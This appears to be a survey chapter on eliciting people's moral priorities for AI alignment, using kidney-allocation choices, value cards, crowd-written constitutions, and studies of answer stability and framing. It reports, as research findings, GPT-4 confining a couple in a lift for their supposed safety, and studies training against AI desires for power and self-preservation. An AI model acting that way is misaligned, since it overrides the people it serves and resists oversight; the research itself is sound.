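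The proof assumes that she treats all the possibilities for the other cases alike. A real respondent might remember giving the first kidney to her relative and choose the stranger next time. Her concern for equality would then affect her answers, but a model with one fixed score per person would record the switch as inconsistency. The practical solution is to ask about whole policies too, as Johnston and colleagues did. Flanigan and Si also suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and using the descriptions to interpret their comparisons, though they have not yet tested this.

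### Forced answers under conflict

Even separable priorities cause trouble when they conflict. Flanigan and Si's model keeps the evidence for each option separate instead of immediately subtracting one from the other. Suppose the committee member's priorities give patient A 0.30 points and patient B 0.25. The difference is only 9% of the total, so if she needs 25% to feel decided, she is in conflict. If A has 0.10 points and B has 0.02, the gap is proportionally large, but her priorities barely support either patient and she may be indifferent. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences, 0.05 and 0.08, and treats both as fairly close calls.

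If the survey forces an answer, the respondent has to settle on one somehow. Flanigan and Si simulated three ways of doing this, using choices among candidates with five features and 40 randomly drawn sets of true weights. The learning software assumed that ordinary Bradley-Terry noise explained everything. The estimated weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Regret is shown as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

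| How an undecided respondent answers | Effect on the weights | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | No consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important decisive priority | Top priority counts for too much | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | Weights shift towards her own features | 2.6% | 39% |

The average looks safe because most choices do not depend on the exact weights. Suppose two features have true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but estimated weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the feature values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the two sets of weights lead to different choices in only about 6% of pairs, and the options in those pairs are usually nearly tied.

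In the worst case, one candidate has values of 1 and 0, and the other has 0.57 and 1. Under the true weights, the second candidate scores clearly higher, at 0.74 to 0.60. Under the estimated weights, the first scores slightly higher, at 0.700 to 0.699, so the system wrongly chooses it and loses 0.14 out of a possible range of 1. Such pairs are rare in random data, but if they are common among a hospital's patients, the average from the simulation will be too optimistic.

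The percentages come from simulations in which the researchers chose how easily respondents became undecided and how they then behaved, so they are not estimates for any real survey. The interviews give some support to the second row of the table, because people who found a choice difficult did fall back on one prominent feature. Nobody has measured how often undecided respondents favour patients like themselves, the behaviour that did the most damage in the simulations.

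### Letting people say they cannot decide

The obvious remedy is to add a third answer, and people use it when they have it. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gave 62 people 15 kidney-allocation choices each, with the option to "flip a coin". They chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers (30%). In a larger study with 40 comparisons each, 106 of 132 people used the option at least once.

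Flanigan and Si looked for similar signs in the transcripts of the kidney interviews, such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and eight people showed them on at least two of the three comparisons. Keswani and colleagues had counted six people as uncertain. The new count is higher partly because it includes hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. Two of the three comparisons were also known to be difficult. The rate of indecision on a typical set of patients is probably lower than 18 in 20.

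Offering a third answer changes the results as well as making people more comfortable. In the smaller study by McElfresh and colleagues, another 60 people had to choose a patient, and they chose the more popular one 83% of the time. When people could flip a coin instead, the more popular patient's share was 89% if the researchers left out the coin flips and 77% if they split each one evenly. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice, which would mean that many people who chose the coin had a preference but didn't think it should decide the matter.

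Letting people decline to choose can change the results greatly when the options differ only slightly. McElfresh and colleagues report that when two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four, people who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker. When they can flip a coin instead, most do. A system built on the forced answers would regularly deny people kidneys because they have one more drink a week.

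Undecided answers reduce the number of questions needed because each one rules out more than a choice does. If the committee member chooses a patient with six more years of life over one with an extra dependent, the developer learns only that a dependent is worth less than six years to her. If she can't decide, a dependent is probably worth about six years, which rules out both much higher and much lower values. In one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, software that used undecided answers brought the error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale that goes up to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, even though the simulated respondents settled every conflict exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers led to an even larger error, 0.34, because it removed the questions with the closest trade-offs.

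Asking people to separate conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of fitting weights, so one extra button covering both may be enough for that purpose. However, the simulated respondents reported their indecision accurately, and the software chose questions to take advantage of it. Flanigan and Si expect that the gain in speed could be smaller with random questions.

People sometimes choose to flip a coin even when two patients are not nearly tied. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to the answers of each of the 106 people who had used the coin-flip option. A near-tie model fitted 29 of them best, but for 22 the best fit was a model in which people flip a coin when both patients have strong claims, even if one claim is stronger. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the numbers are rough. Still, software that treats every coin flip as a tie will misjudge some respondents.

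The wording of the option matters because "Flip a coin" could mean that she has no view, that she refuses to choose, or that she thinks a lottery is the fairest way to allocate the kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which gave similar choices to language models, tried alternatives such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". For human respondents, a developer could use the neutral "I cannot decide" and occasionally ask why. If she answers that a lottery would be fairer, she has made a decision, and the system should record it as a rule for such cases instead of using it to adjust her weights.

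## Asking for principles in people's own words

If the committee member thinks a lottery should settle close cases, she can write that in one sentence, whereas a developer might not discover it from hundreds of her comparisons. She can also write "Every blood group should get its share over the years", a policy-level priority that comparisons of single cases miss. A free-text principle doesn't depend on the developer's list of features. But somebody then has to decide what her sentence means in each case.

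### The reasons behind a choice

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the philosophical case for asking people for their principles. It describes a decision as a process in which a person evaluates the options by different standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then chooses. A developer who records only the choice has to guess which standards she used and how she weighed them, which makes it hard to predict what she would think of options she has never seen.

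A developer who infers a principle from someone's choice can easily infer the wrong one. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" An annotator compared two replies that both asked for clarification, and preferred the longer one, which named the words that made no sense. The annotator's written explanation was about tone. The other reply had asked the user to rephrase the message "in English", which seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, a developer might conclude that the annotator likes detail. Principles about detail and courtesy both fit the choice, but they would lead to different chatbots.

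Some psychologists doubt that the reasons people give for their choices caused them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify a choice even if they did not cause it. Justification is enough for a developer who wants the system to act on grounds that people would defend.

### What a sentence leaves open

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes the opposing point, drawing on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Even a clearly stated principle can leave open which facts matter, what it requires in a particular case, and how much weight it has relative to other principles. A longer list of principles does not solve this, because someone still has to decide which one takes precedence and what to do when none applies.

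In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it reinterpreted the same law and let the couple out, because longer confinement might do more harm than good.

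Razeghi adds that a system also interprets its principles when it decides whether to answer, refuse or ask a clarifying question. Datasets of ready-made answers cannot show how often a model would do each.

The two arguments are compatible. Reasons give an interpreter more information than choices alone do, but they still need interpretation. The methods below differ mainly in how much of that interpretation happens while the respondent is still available to answer questions.

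### Interviews and value cards

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which a chatbot interviews each participant. The participant first picks one of three difficult requests, such as a question from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot, built on GPT-4, then asks what an AI system should consider when it replies. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.

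The interviewer then writes a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things the participant pays attention to when acting on the value. The card leaves out anything that is only a means to another end. The participant can edit it until it seems right. The cards separate values that people often call by the same name. Under "honesty", for example, one card might be about the strength of the evidence, and another about how a listener could misunderstand the wording.

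Next, participants read short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context, and say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network is the moral graph. The researchers then find the leading values for a context with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, which ranks a value higher if many arrows point to it, especially arrows from other highly ranked values.

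Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a value card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle in which each value counted as wiser than the one before. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others had judged another value wiser than theirs. The value expressed most often by women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, although it would have slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

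People evidently recognised themselves in their cards, but there is little evidence on whether a card predicts what they would say about new cases. Participants endorsed cards written for other requests about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%), which the researchers take as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. But the software had already selected the cards closest in theme to each participant's own value, and a card vague enough to suit any request would also pass this test. GPT-4 writes both the cards and the stories, so its biases could enter twice. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the vote.

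The method also handles prohibitions poorly. If the committee member says that race must never affect who gets a kidney, the interviewer will ask what the rule is for and turn her answer into a list of things to pay attention to. But she may have meant the rule exactly as she stated it, and a toggle would have recorded that.

### Statements and votes from a thousand people

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, leaves nearly all the interpreting until after people have stated their principles. As He and colleagues describe it, about 1,000 American adults used the website Polis to propose principles for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis identifies groups of people with similar opinions, and the organisers kept statements with enough support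 within those groups. The organisers then reworded each statement as an instruction to choose the response that has more of some quality.

The instructions have this form because developers use them to have a model compare responses. In Constitutional AI, a language model writes pairs of responses, and a model acting as judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle drawn at random from the list. These choices then replace human comparisons as training data.

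Participants in this process agree on a wording, but they may not agree on what it means. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the shared "values" included statements that the AI should be fun and should always do the right thing. Vague wording also helps lawmakers agree, as He and colleagues point out, because each can support the law under their own reading. A process that keeps the most widely supported statements will therefore tend to favour vague ones. Clearer proposals often conflicted. For example, one asked the AI to accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another opposed training it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

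Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with similar samples. Participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation higher than Polis on every relevant question, including whether they trusted the process. However, the researchers had designed Moral Graph Elicitation themselves, and the ratings were about taking part, so they do not show which method leads to a better system.

### Principles from written reasons

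Bell and colleagues derive principles from text that people have already written. Annotators' reasons for preferring one chatbot response to another yield what the researchers call contextual principles. General principles come from a survey in which people, before talking to any of the study's models, described how an AI system should behave.

A language model first rewrites each text as one or more principles, and software groups those with similar meanings. The language model then summarises the most central principles in each group. The researchers score a contextual principle by how well it predicts the annotators' choices, and a general principle by how similar the principles in its group are. The five highest-scoring principles of each kind form a constitution of ten principles.

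They use both kinds because people seldom mention things that a model already does well. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the annotators' reasons but in 11.5% of the general descriptions. For safety, the figures were 2.5% and 10.7%. The kidney survey has the same weakness, because nobody will explain a choice by saying that race should not count if the patients' profiles do not mention race.

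Bell and colleagues compared the method's constitution with one from an older method that infers principles from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new one for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favoured the new one, two favoured the older one, and six rated them equal. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed little preference between the two sets, and the clearest difference, on fairness, favoured the principles from the older method.

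Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, but there may be a simpler explanation. The older method produced only advice on style and helpfulness, such as using clear structure and answering the question directly. Each of these principles is unobjectionable, and a reader would have to see the whole list to notice that it contains no ethical principles.

The researchers also trained a small language model on each constitution. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%) and social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). They differed much more on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses under the new constitution and 37% under the old one.

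It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from people's reasons, because the new constitution also drew on the general descriptions. All 70 survey comments supporting safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, so the general principles may explain most of the difference. Testing a constitution based only on the annotators' reasons would have settled this.

The researchers also instructed the language model to leave out contextual details when it summarised a group, so the committee member's "Parents of young children should come first, unless the other patient would live much longer" could easily lose its exception. One of the ten final principles is that the AI should act impartially and without bias, which leaves a great deal to interpret. Bell and colleagues regard such constitutions as drafts for the people affected to discuss and ratify.

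### One broad principle or many narrow ones

A very short principle can work surprisingly well if the model already has a good idea of what it means. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity" with detailed principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. In each case, they used a language model's verdicts to train a second model to score responses.

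The broad principle was almost as effective as the detailed ones at discouraging the five traits. Crowdworkers found a chatbot trained on it nearly as harmless as one trained on principles aimed at specific harms. The result depended on using large models, and detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a later paper on robot behaviour, describes the one-line constitution as very effective and uses it as a baseline.

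Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the short constitution has a significant drawback because it leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. They mostly tested behaviour that few people would defend, so the model's idea of what is best for humanity probably matched most people's. A hospital could not count on the same agreement about whether a parent should get a kidney before a patient who would live longer. The model would give an answer, but hardly any of it would come from the people whose principle it was applying.

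Long lists of narrow principles also have problems. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but creates more conflicts, while making the principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. Either way, an interpreter has to use discretion, meaning the freedom to decide what the principles do not settle.

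### How far interpreters disagree

Buyl and colleagues measured this discretion using two public datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot responses, and 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one each principle favoured, if either. At least two principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles that favoured a response all favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

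Even when the principles agreed on which response was better, the human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators were not asked to apply these 21 principles, and GPT-4o decided which response the principles favoured. When GPT-4o chose between the responses itself, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time in the first dataset and 6.9% in the second. Some of the annotators' apparent arbitrariness is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles.

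The finished system may also resolve conflicts between principles differently from the annotators. Buyl and colleagues inferred a ranking of the principles from which ones the annotators favored when principles conflicted. Models trained to predict the annotators' choices ranked the principles similarly, but chatbots trained using those models did not. In the first dataset, one small chatbot put 71% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the annotators, about the same as before this training (69%).

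He and colleagues tested one rule at a time, so conflicts between rules could not explain any disagreement. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude, and asked five other language models whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed in over 85% of conversations for each of two rules, one about recognising everyone's right to equality and fair treatment and the other about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The второй rule closely resembles the principle that had worked well for Kundu and colleagues.

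These figures sound worse than they are, because a single model giving a different answer counts as disagreement. If each of five models independently departs from the usual answer 13% of the time, they will fail to agree in about half of all cases. For disagreement to reach 85% of cases, each model would have to depart from the usual answer about 32% of the time, which is still a lot for a rule about equality.

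Many of the disagreements may have been about whether the rule applied at all. A response about spreadsheets neither recognises nor denies anyone's right to equality, so one model might classify it as complying and another as not complying. Kundu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using questions written to bring out the traits they were studying. They also relied on a single model's interpretation, so there was no second interpretation to compare it with.

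### What brings interpretations closer together

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell all five models how to read the rule. They wrote twelve such instructions based on the methods courts use to interpret statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the wording or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, which included the equality rule, the models usually agreed more when given the same instruction than when given none. The improvement varied, and only a few instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

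The other remedy was to reword the rule. A language model proposed new versions, and a judge model applied each one while following each of the twelve instructions in turn. The researchers selected the versions that produced the most consistent verdicts. The table gives three shortened examples. A score of 0 means all twelve verdicts agree, 1 means they are evenly split, and a single dissenting verdict gives 0.41.

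| Original rule | Reworded rule | Average disagreement before | Average disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.41 | 0.03 |

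Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet the first two rewordings are easier to apply partly because they require less. A cake recipe, for example, satisfies a rule against condoning torture even though it does not oppose torture. If the person who proposed the rule wanted the system to speak out against cruelty, the new version no longer requires that. He et al. accept that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended, so a developer should show the author any rewording before using it.

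People's reasons for a principle can also help with interpreting it. He et al. note that courts can consult records of why lawmakers passed a statute, while AI constitutions have no such records. A developer can create them by asking people for their reasons and storing each explanation with the principle it explains.

### Applying "be fair to everyone"

Courts also rely on past decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that rules and cases depend on each other. With a rule such as "no vehicles in the park", people learn what counts as a vehicle from examples, but the examples are useful only if people know which details matter. Caputo offers a theory without measurements, but a small example shows how rules and cases can work together.

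Suppose the committee member's whole principle is "Be fair to everyone", and a language model has to apply it to three pairs of patients who are otherwise alike. Ann has waited six years for a kidney and Ben one. Carla and Dev have waited equally long, but very few kidneys would suit Carla, while most would suit Dev. Eve has waited six years and Farid only one, but very few kidneys would suit Farid. The model could reasonably read the principle in at least three ways.

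| Pair | Everyone gets the same chance | The longest wait comes first | The patient with the fewest other chances comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann or Ben | Draw lots | Ann | Draw lots |
| Carla or Dev | Draw lots | Draw lots | Carla |
| Eve or Farid | Draw lots | Eve | Farid |

The readings give conflicting answers for every pair, including three different answers for Eve and Farid. The developer shows her the table, and she adds an exception: "A patient whom very few kidneys would suit comes first." That settles two of the pairs, in favor of Carla and Farid. It doesn't help with Ann and Ben, because neither is hard to match.

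She could instead describe a case she has already decided. Of two easily matched patients, one had waited four years and the other three. She chose the first "because she had been in the queue longer". This precedent favours Ann and rules out always giving everyone the same chance. It leaves open whether being hard to match matters more than a long wait, or whether it matters at all when the waits are equal.

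| What the model has besides the principle | Ann or Ben | Carla or Dev | Eve or Farid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Open | Open | Open |
| The exception | Ann or draw lots | Carla | Farid |
| The precedent | Ann | Carla or draw lots | Eve or Farid |
| Both | Ann | Carla | Farid |

The precedent is useful mainly because she gave her reason. If she had recorded only her choice, and the patient with the longer wait had also had a child, the model might have treated the case as support for giving parents priority.

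Some cases remain open even with both additions. It is unclear whether "very few" includes a patient whom one kidney in ten would suit. The exception also puts Farid first however long Eve has waited, and the committee member may not have meant that if Eve had waited fifteen years. A developer can look for such cases in advance by having several language models apply the committee member's text to the system's list of decisions. The developer can then ask her about the cases on which the models disagree, and each decision she explains becomes another precedent.

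## Checking whether answers survive repetition and rewording

A committee member's decision is useful as a precedent only if she would make it again next week. The same is true of the choices behind a fitted weight, or a toggle she set in thirty seconds. A developer can check by repeating some questions on another day, which shows how much her answers vary, and by rewording them, which shows how much her answers depend on the wording. Both checks are necessary because a misleading wording can push her toward the same answer every time.

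### Setting up the retest

The developer picks a few pairs of patients to repeat, including some with an obvious answer and some on which people disagree. These are mixed in with new pairs in sessions on different days. Each time, the software randomly swaps the two patients' positions and changes the order of their features. Suppose the committee member tends to click on the left-hand patient when she is tired. If the same patient were always on the left, this habit would look like a steady preference, but swapping the patients makes her answers inconsistent, which exposes the habit. Swapping also makes it harder for her to recognise a pair and repeat her last answer from memory.

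Response stability is how often a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If someone sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses patient A eight times, their stability on that pair is 80%. Stability can't fall below 50%, because one of the two patients must get at least half of the choices.

Short retests make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who chose between two patients by tossing a coin would have no preference, but one patient would often come out ahead by luck. If stability is measured as the share of answers that go to the patient chosen more often, theirs would average 75% after two answers, 66% after six and 59% after twenty. A developer who can ask only twice should therefore report how often the two answers differ, which does not have this bias.

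### Two studies of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues retested people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their larger study, each session had 60 questions, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Of the 82 people they recruited, 52 answered at least half of all the questions and stayed in the analysis. Average stability was about 99% on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the three contested ones. Individual stability on the contested pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

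Carelessness probably explains little of this. The researchers discarded any session in which someone failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. People also had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. On contested pairs, people took a median of eight seconds when they departed from their usual answer and six when they kept to it, so they seem to have been hesitating rather than rushing.

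Answers to close calls were the least stable. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the contested pairs, people with a smaller gap changed their answers more often. This complicates active learning, because the software will tend to pick the questions that people answer least consistently.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions each. The patients now had eight features, and people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients.

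The stability of people's answers seems to depend more on how much the patients' features conflict than on how many features differ. This may explain why Boerstler and colleagues found no clear link between stability and the number of features on which the patients differed, while Keswani and colleagues found less stability where there were more trade-offs. In one of Boerstler's easy pairs, the patients differed on all five features, and four of the five favoured the same patient. The contested pairs also differed on all five, but the features were split three to two. In the later study, the easiest pairs differed on all eight features, most of which favoured one patient. People were less stable on pairs that differed on only four features, two favouring each patient.

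### Models of the same person on different days

Six repeated pairs cannot show whether someone's whole approach has changed, so Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and used the models to predict who would get the kidney in every possible pair.

| Models compared | Predictions that agreed |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of a simulated person who always follows the same rules | 88.6% |
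| Two sessions of the same real person | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 73.4% |

In these figures, people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, partly because each model in the middle row is based on a single session of about 60 answers, while those in the last row use all of a person's sessions. The smaller samples make the models less accurate, which lowers the agreement between them. The session models for the simulated person, who never made a mistake, still disagreed on about 11% of pairs, so more than half of the 20% disagreement for real people may be fitting error.

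Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. Some probably do, but the simulation did not include people whose weights stay fixed and who waver on close decisions. The models fitted to their answers would also differ slightly from day to day.

Keswani and colleagues measured how instability affects a system's predictions. They split people at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how well their session models agreed, then compared the 153 people in the less stable half on both with the 147 in the more stable half on both. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. With one small language model trained on everyone's answers, it was 5 points higher, though this model was less accurate for all groups. The individual models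 also tended to get worse for the less stable group as more time passed after training.

Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone chooses the same patient 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that patient will be right 86% of the time, and no model that sees only the patients' features can do better. The same limit helps explain why the rule-based model of Cousins and colleagues, at about 90% accuracy, barely improved on fixed weights. For the people whose choices it predicted, average stability on the repeated pairs was 93% in one study and 96% in the other. Those pairs were not selected at random, but the figures suggest there was little left for a more detailed model to predict.

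### How much a single answer tells the developer

Suppose the committee member chooses patient A 86% of the time and patient B 14% of the time. Two of her answers will differ if she chooses A and then B, or B and then A:

(0.86 × 0.14) + (0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 0.24

If the developer asks three times and takes the majority, the result will be her usual answer whenever she gives it at least twice:

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.947

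| Response stability | Chance that two answers differ | Majority of three gives the usual answer | Majority of five gives the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 86% | 24% | 95% | 98% |
| 72% | 40% | 81% | 86% |
| 60% | 48% | 65% | 68% |

These figures assume that her chance of choosing A stays the same and, like the earlier calculation about age groups, that her answers are independent. The developer would learn less from three answers given in one sitting and in the same mood.

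Applying the 86% row to a whole group also assumes that everyone is equally stable. Suppose instead that half the respondents never waver and the other half are 72% stable. The average is still 86%, and the spread between people is close to what Boerstler and colleagues found on the contested pairs. Two answers from the same person now differ only 20% of the time, but the majority of three matches that person's usual answer 90% of the time instead of 95%. The extra questions add nothing for people who never waver, and the others would need more than three.

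So it makes sense to repeat only the questions on which a person seems to waver. Even then, the majority answer can be misleading. If the committee member would choose one patient over the other only 55% of the time, the developer could ask her a hundred times to find out which one she slightly favours, but recording that she is nearly undecided would be more accurate.

Published figures on instability can measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and again about a week later. In 14% of cases, the second rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from the first. This figure is the chance that two answers differ, so it is comparable to the 24% in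 the kidney example, not to that example's 14% instability. Under the same assumptions, a 14% chance of differing answers corresponds to a stability of about 92%.

Their results also show that answers on a finer scale are less stable. Although only 14% of the ratings changed sides, 49% changed in some way. About 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, and the remaining 24% stayed on the same side but became stronger or weaker. A developer who records only which side people take will get a fairly stable answer, but the exact rating has about an even chance of being different a week later.

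### Noise or a change of mind

People sometimes change an answer because they have learned something. The committee member may have thought more about a case, or discussed it with a friend whose father is on dialysis. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that philosophers need not worry about instability when people revise their judgments for reasons. If a developer averaged her old and new answers, the result would be a view she never held.

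Response stability cannot distinguish learning from noise. If the committee member sees a pair six times and answers A, A, A, B, B, B, her stability is 50%, the same as if she had answered A, B, B, A, B, A. The first sequence suggests a change of mind and the second suggests wavering, but one sequence is weak evidence. Three As and three Bs can come in 20 orders, two of which switch only once, so chance alone would produce a single switch in one of every ten such sequences. The evidence for a change of mind is stronger if several pairs switch at about the same time and a single reason, such as caring more about children than before, would explain them all.

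Keswani and colleagues found that people who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and the most important feature gained weight. They may have been discovering what mattered to them, since people often start with a complicated view and simplify it as they make more choices. Or they may have been tired, since looking at one feature is easier than weighing eight, and sessions averaged 22 minutes according to the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). The system should follow their later answers if they were learning, but their earlier ones are probably better if they were tired.

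Another 55 people often changed their answers, although their session models stayed fairly similar. They used many features throughout, so they may have had stable weights but found many of the choices close. The 153 people whose answers and session models were both unstable also used many features, but the importance of each feature kept shifting. They answered faster than the group of 55. They may have judged each case afresh, or they may not have been thinking very hard.

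As Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, choices alone do not show why someone changed an answer. Timing could help a developer distinguish fatigue from learning. Fatigue should build up during a session and fade after a rest, while anything the committee member has learned should still affect her answers the next morning. The developer can compare her answers to the last ten questions of one session with her answers to the first ten of the next.

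The developer can also show her both of her answers to the same pair and ask which one she stands by, and why. People can come up with a reason for almost anything, so the developer should test hers on new cases. If she says children have come to matter more to her, she should now favour parents in pairs she has never seen. If she doesn't favour them, the change was probably noise. If she can't choose between her two answers, the developer should record her as undecided.

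### Wording and order

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by the wording or order of questions when the facts stay the same. The dispute over equal treatment in self-driving cars, described earlier, may be an example. A retest with the same wording cannot reveal such effects, so researchers usually give different versions of a question to different groups and compare the answers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether expertise protects people from being swayed by wording. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One problem described a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. A safe programme would save 200 of them for certain, and a risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four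 chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. A similar problem concerned a nuclear accident.

The participants also judged two ways of stopping a runaway boxcar from killing five people. In one, someone flips a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a person into its path or pulls a lever that drops a person there.

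| Judgment | What changed | Share giving this judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the risky programme | "Die" or "saved" | 79% or 32% |
| Other academics choosing the risky programme | "Die" or "saved" | 83% or 43% |
| Pushing and switching are morally equivalent | Push first or switch first | 45% or 24% |
| Dropping and switching are morally equivalent | Drop first or switch first | 70% or 46% |

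The phrase "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would give respondents a good reason to favour the safe programme more in that wording. But this reading does not explain why people's answers were less extreme when they had just seen a similar problem in the opposite wording.

Asking people to think harder did not help. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider how they would respond to other descriptions of the case. They took nearly twice as long or more, but the effects were no smaller. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no smaller effects among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. A developer therefore cannot rely on instructions to think carefully, or on respondents' assurance that they have made up their minds.

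The order of cases may affect which principles people endorse, as well as how they judge the cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), order affected whether philosophers agreed that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Agreement was 62% with one order and 46% with the other. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, but it found that philosophers' views on another principle, about harming someone face to face, depended on whether they had read the push case or the lever case. To be safe, a developer who wants free-text principles should ask for them before showing any cases, or give different respondents different cases.

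### Whether most judgments survive

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that framing effects are less damaging than they look. She estimates how many people would have answered differently if they had seen the other version. In one example, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Of the people who first read about a buyer who was a stranger, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. The order therefore determined the answer for about 22% of people, and the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order.

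Across the framing effects Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same under a different framing. Most of the studies used strange dilemmas on which people had no settled view, so she expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable. That seems plausible, although a kidney committee would also face mostly unfamiliar dilemmas.

The 80% figure may be too optimistic for elicitation, because Demaree-Cotton left out studies in which people had to choose an option but weren't asked for a moral judgment, such as the original version of the disease problem. By her method, only 53% of philosophers' answers to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version would have stayed the same when the wording changed. People also choose between options in pairwise comparisons, though Boerstler and colleagues did ask who *should* get the kidney.

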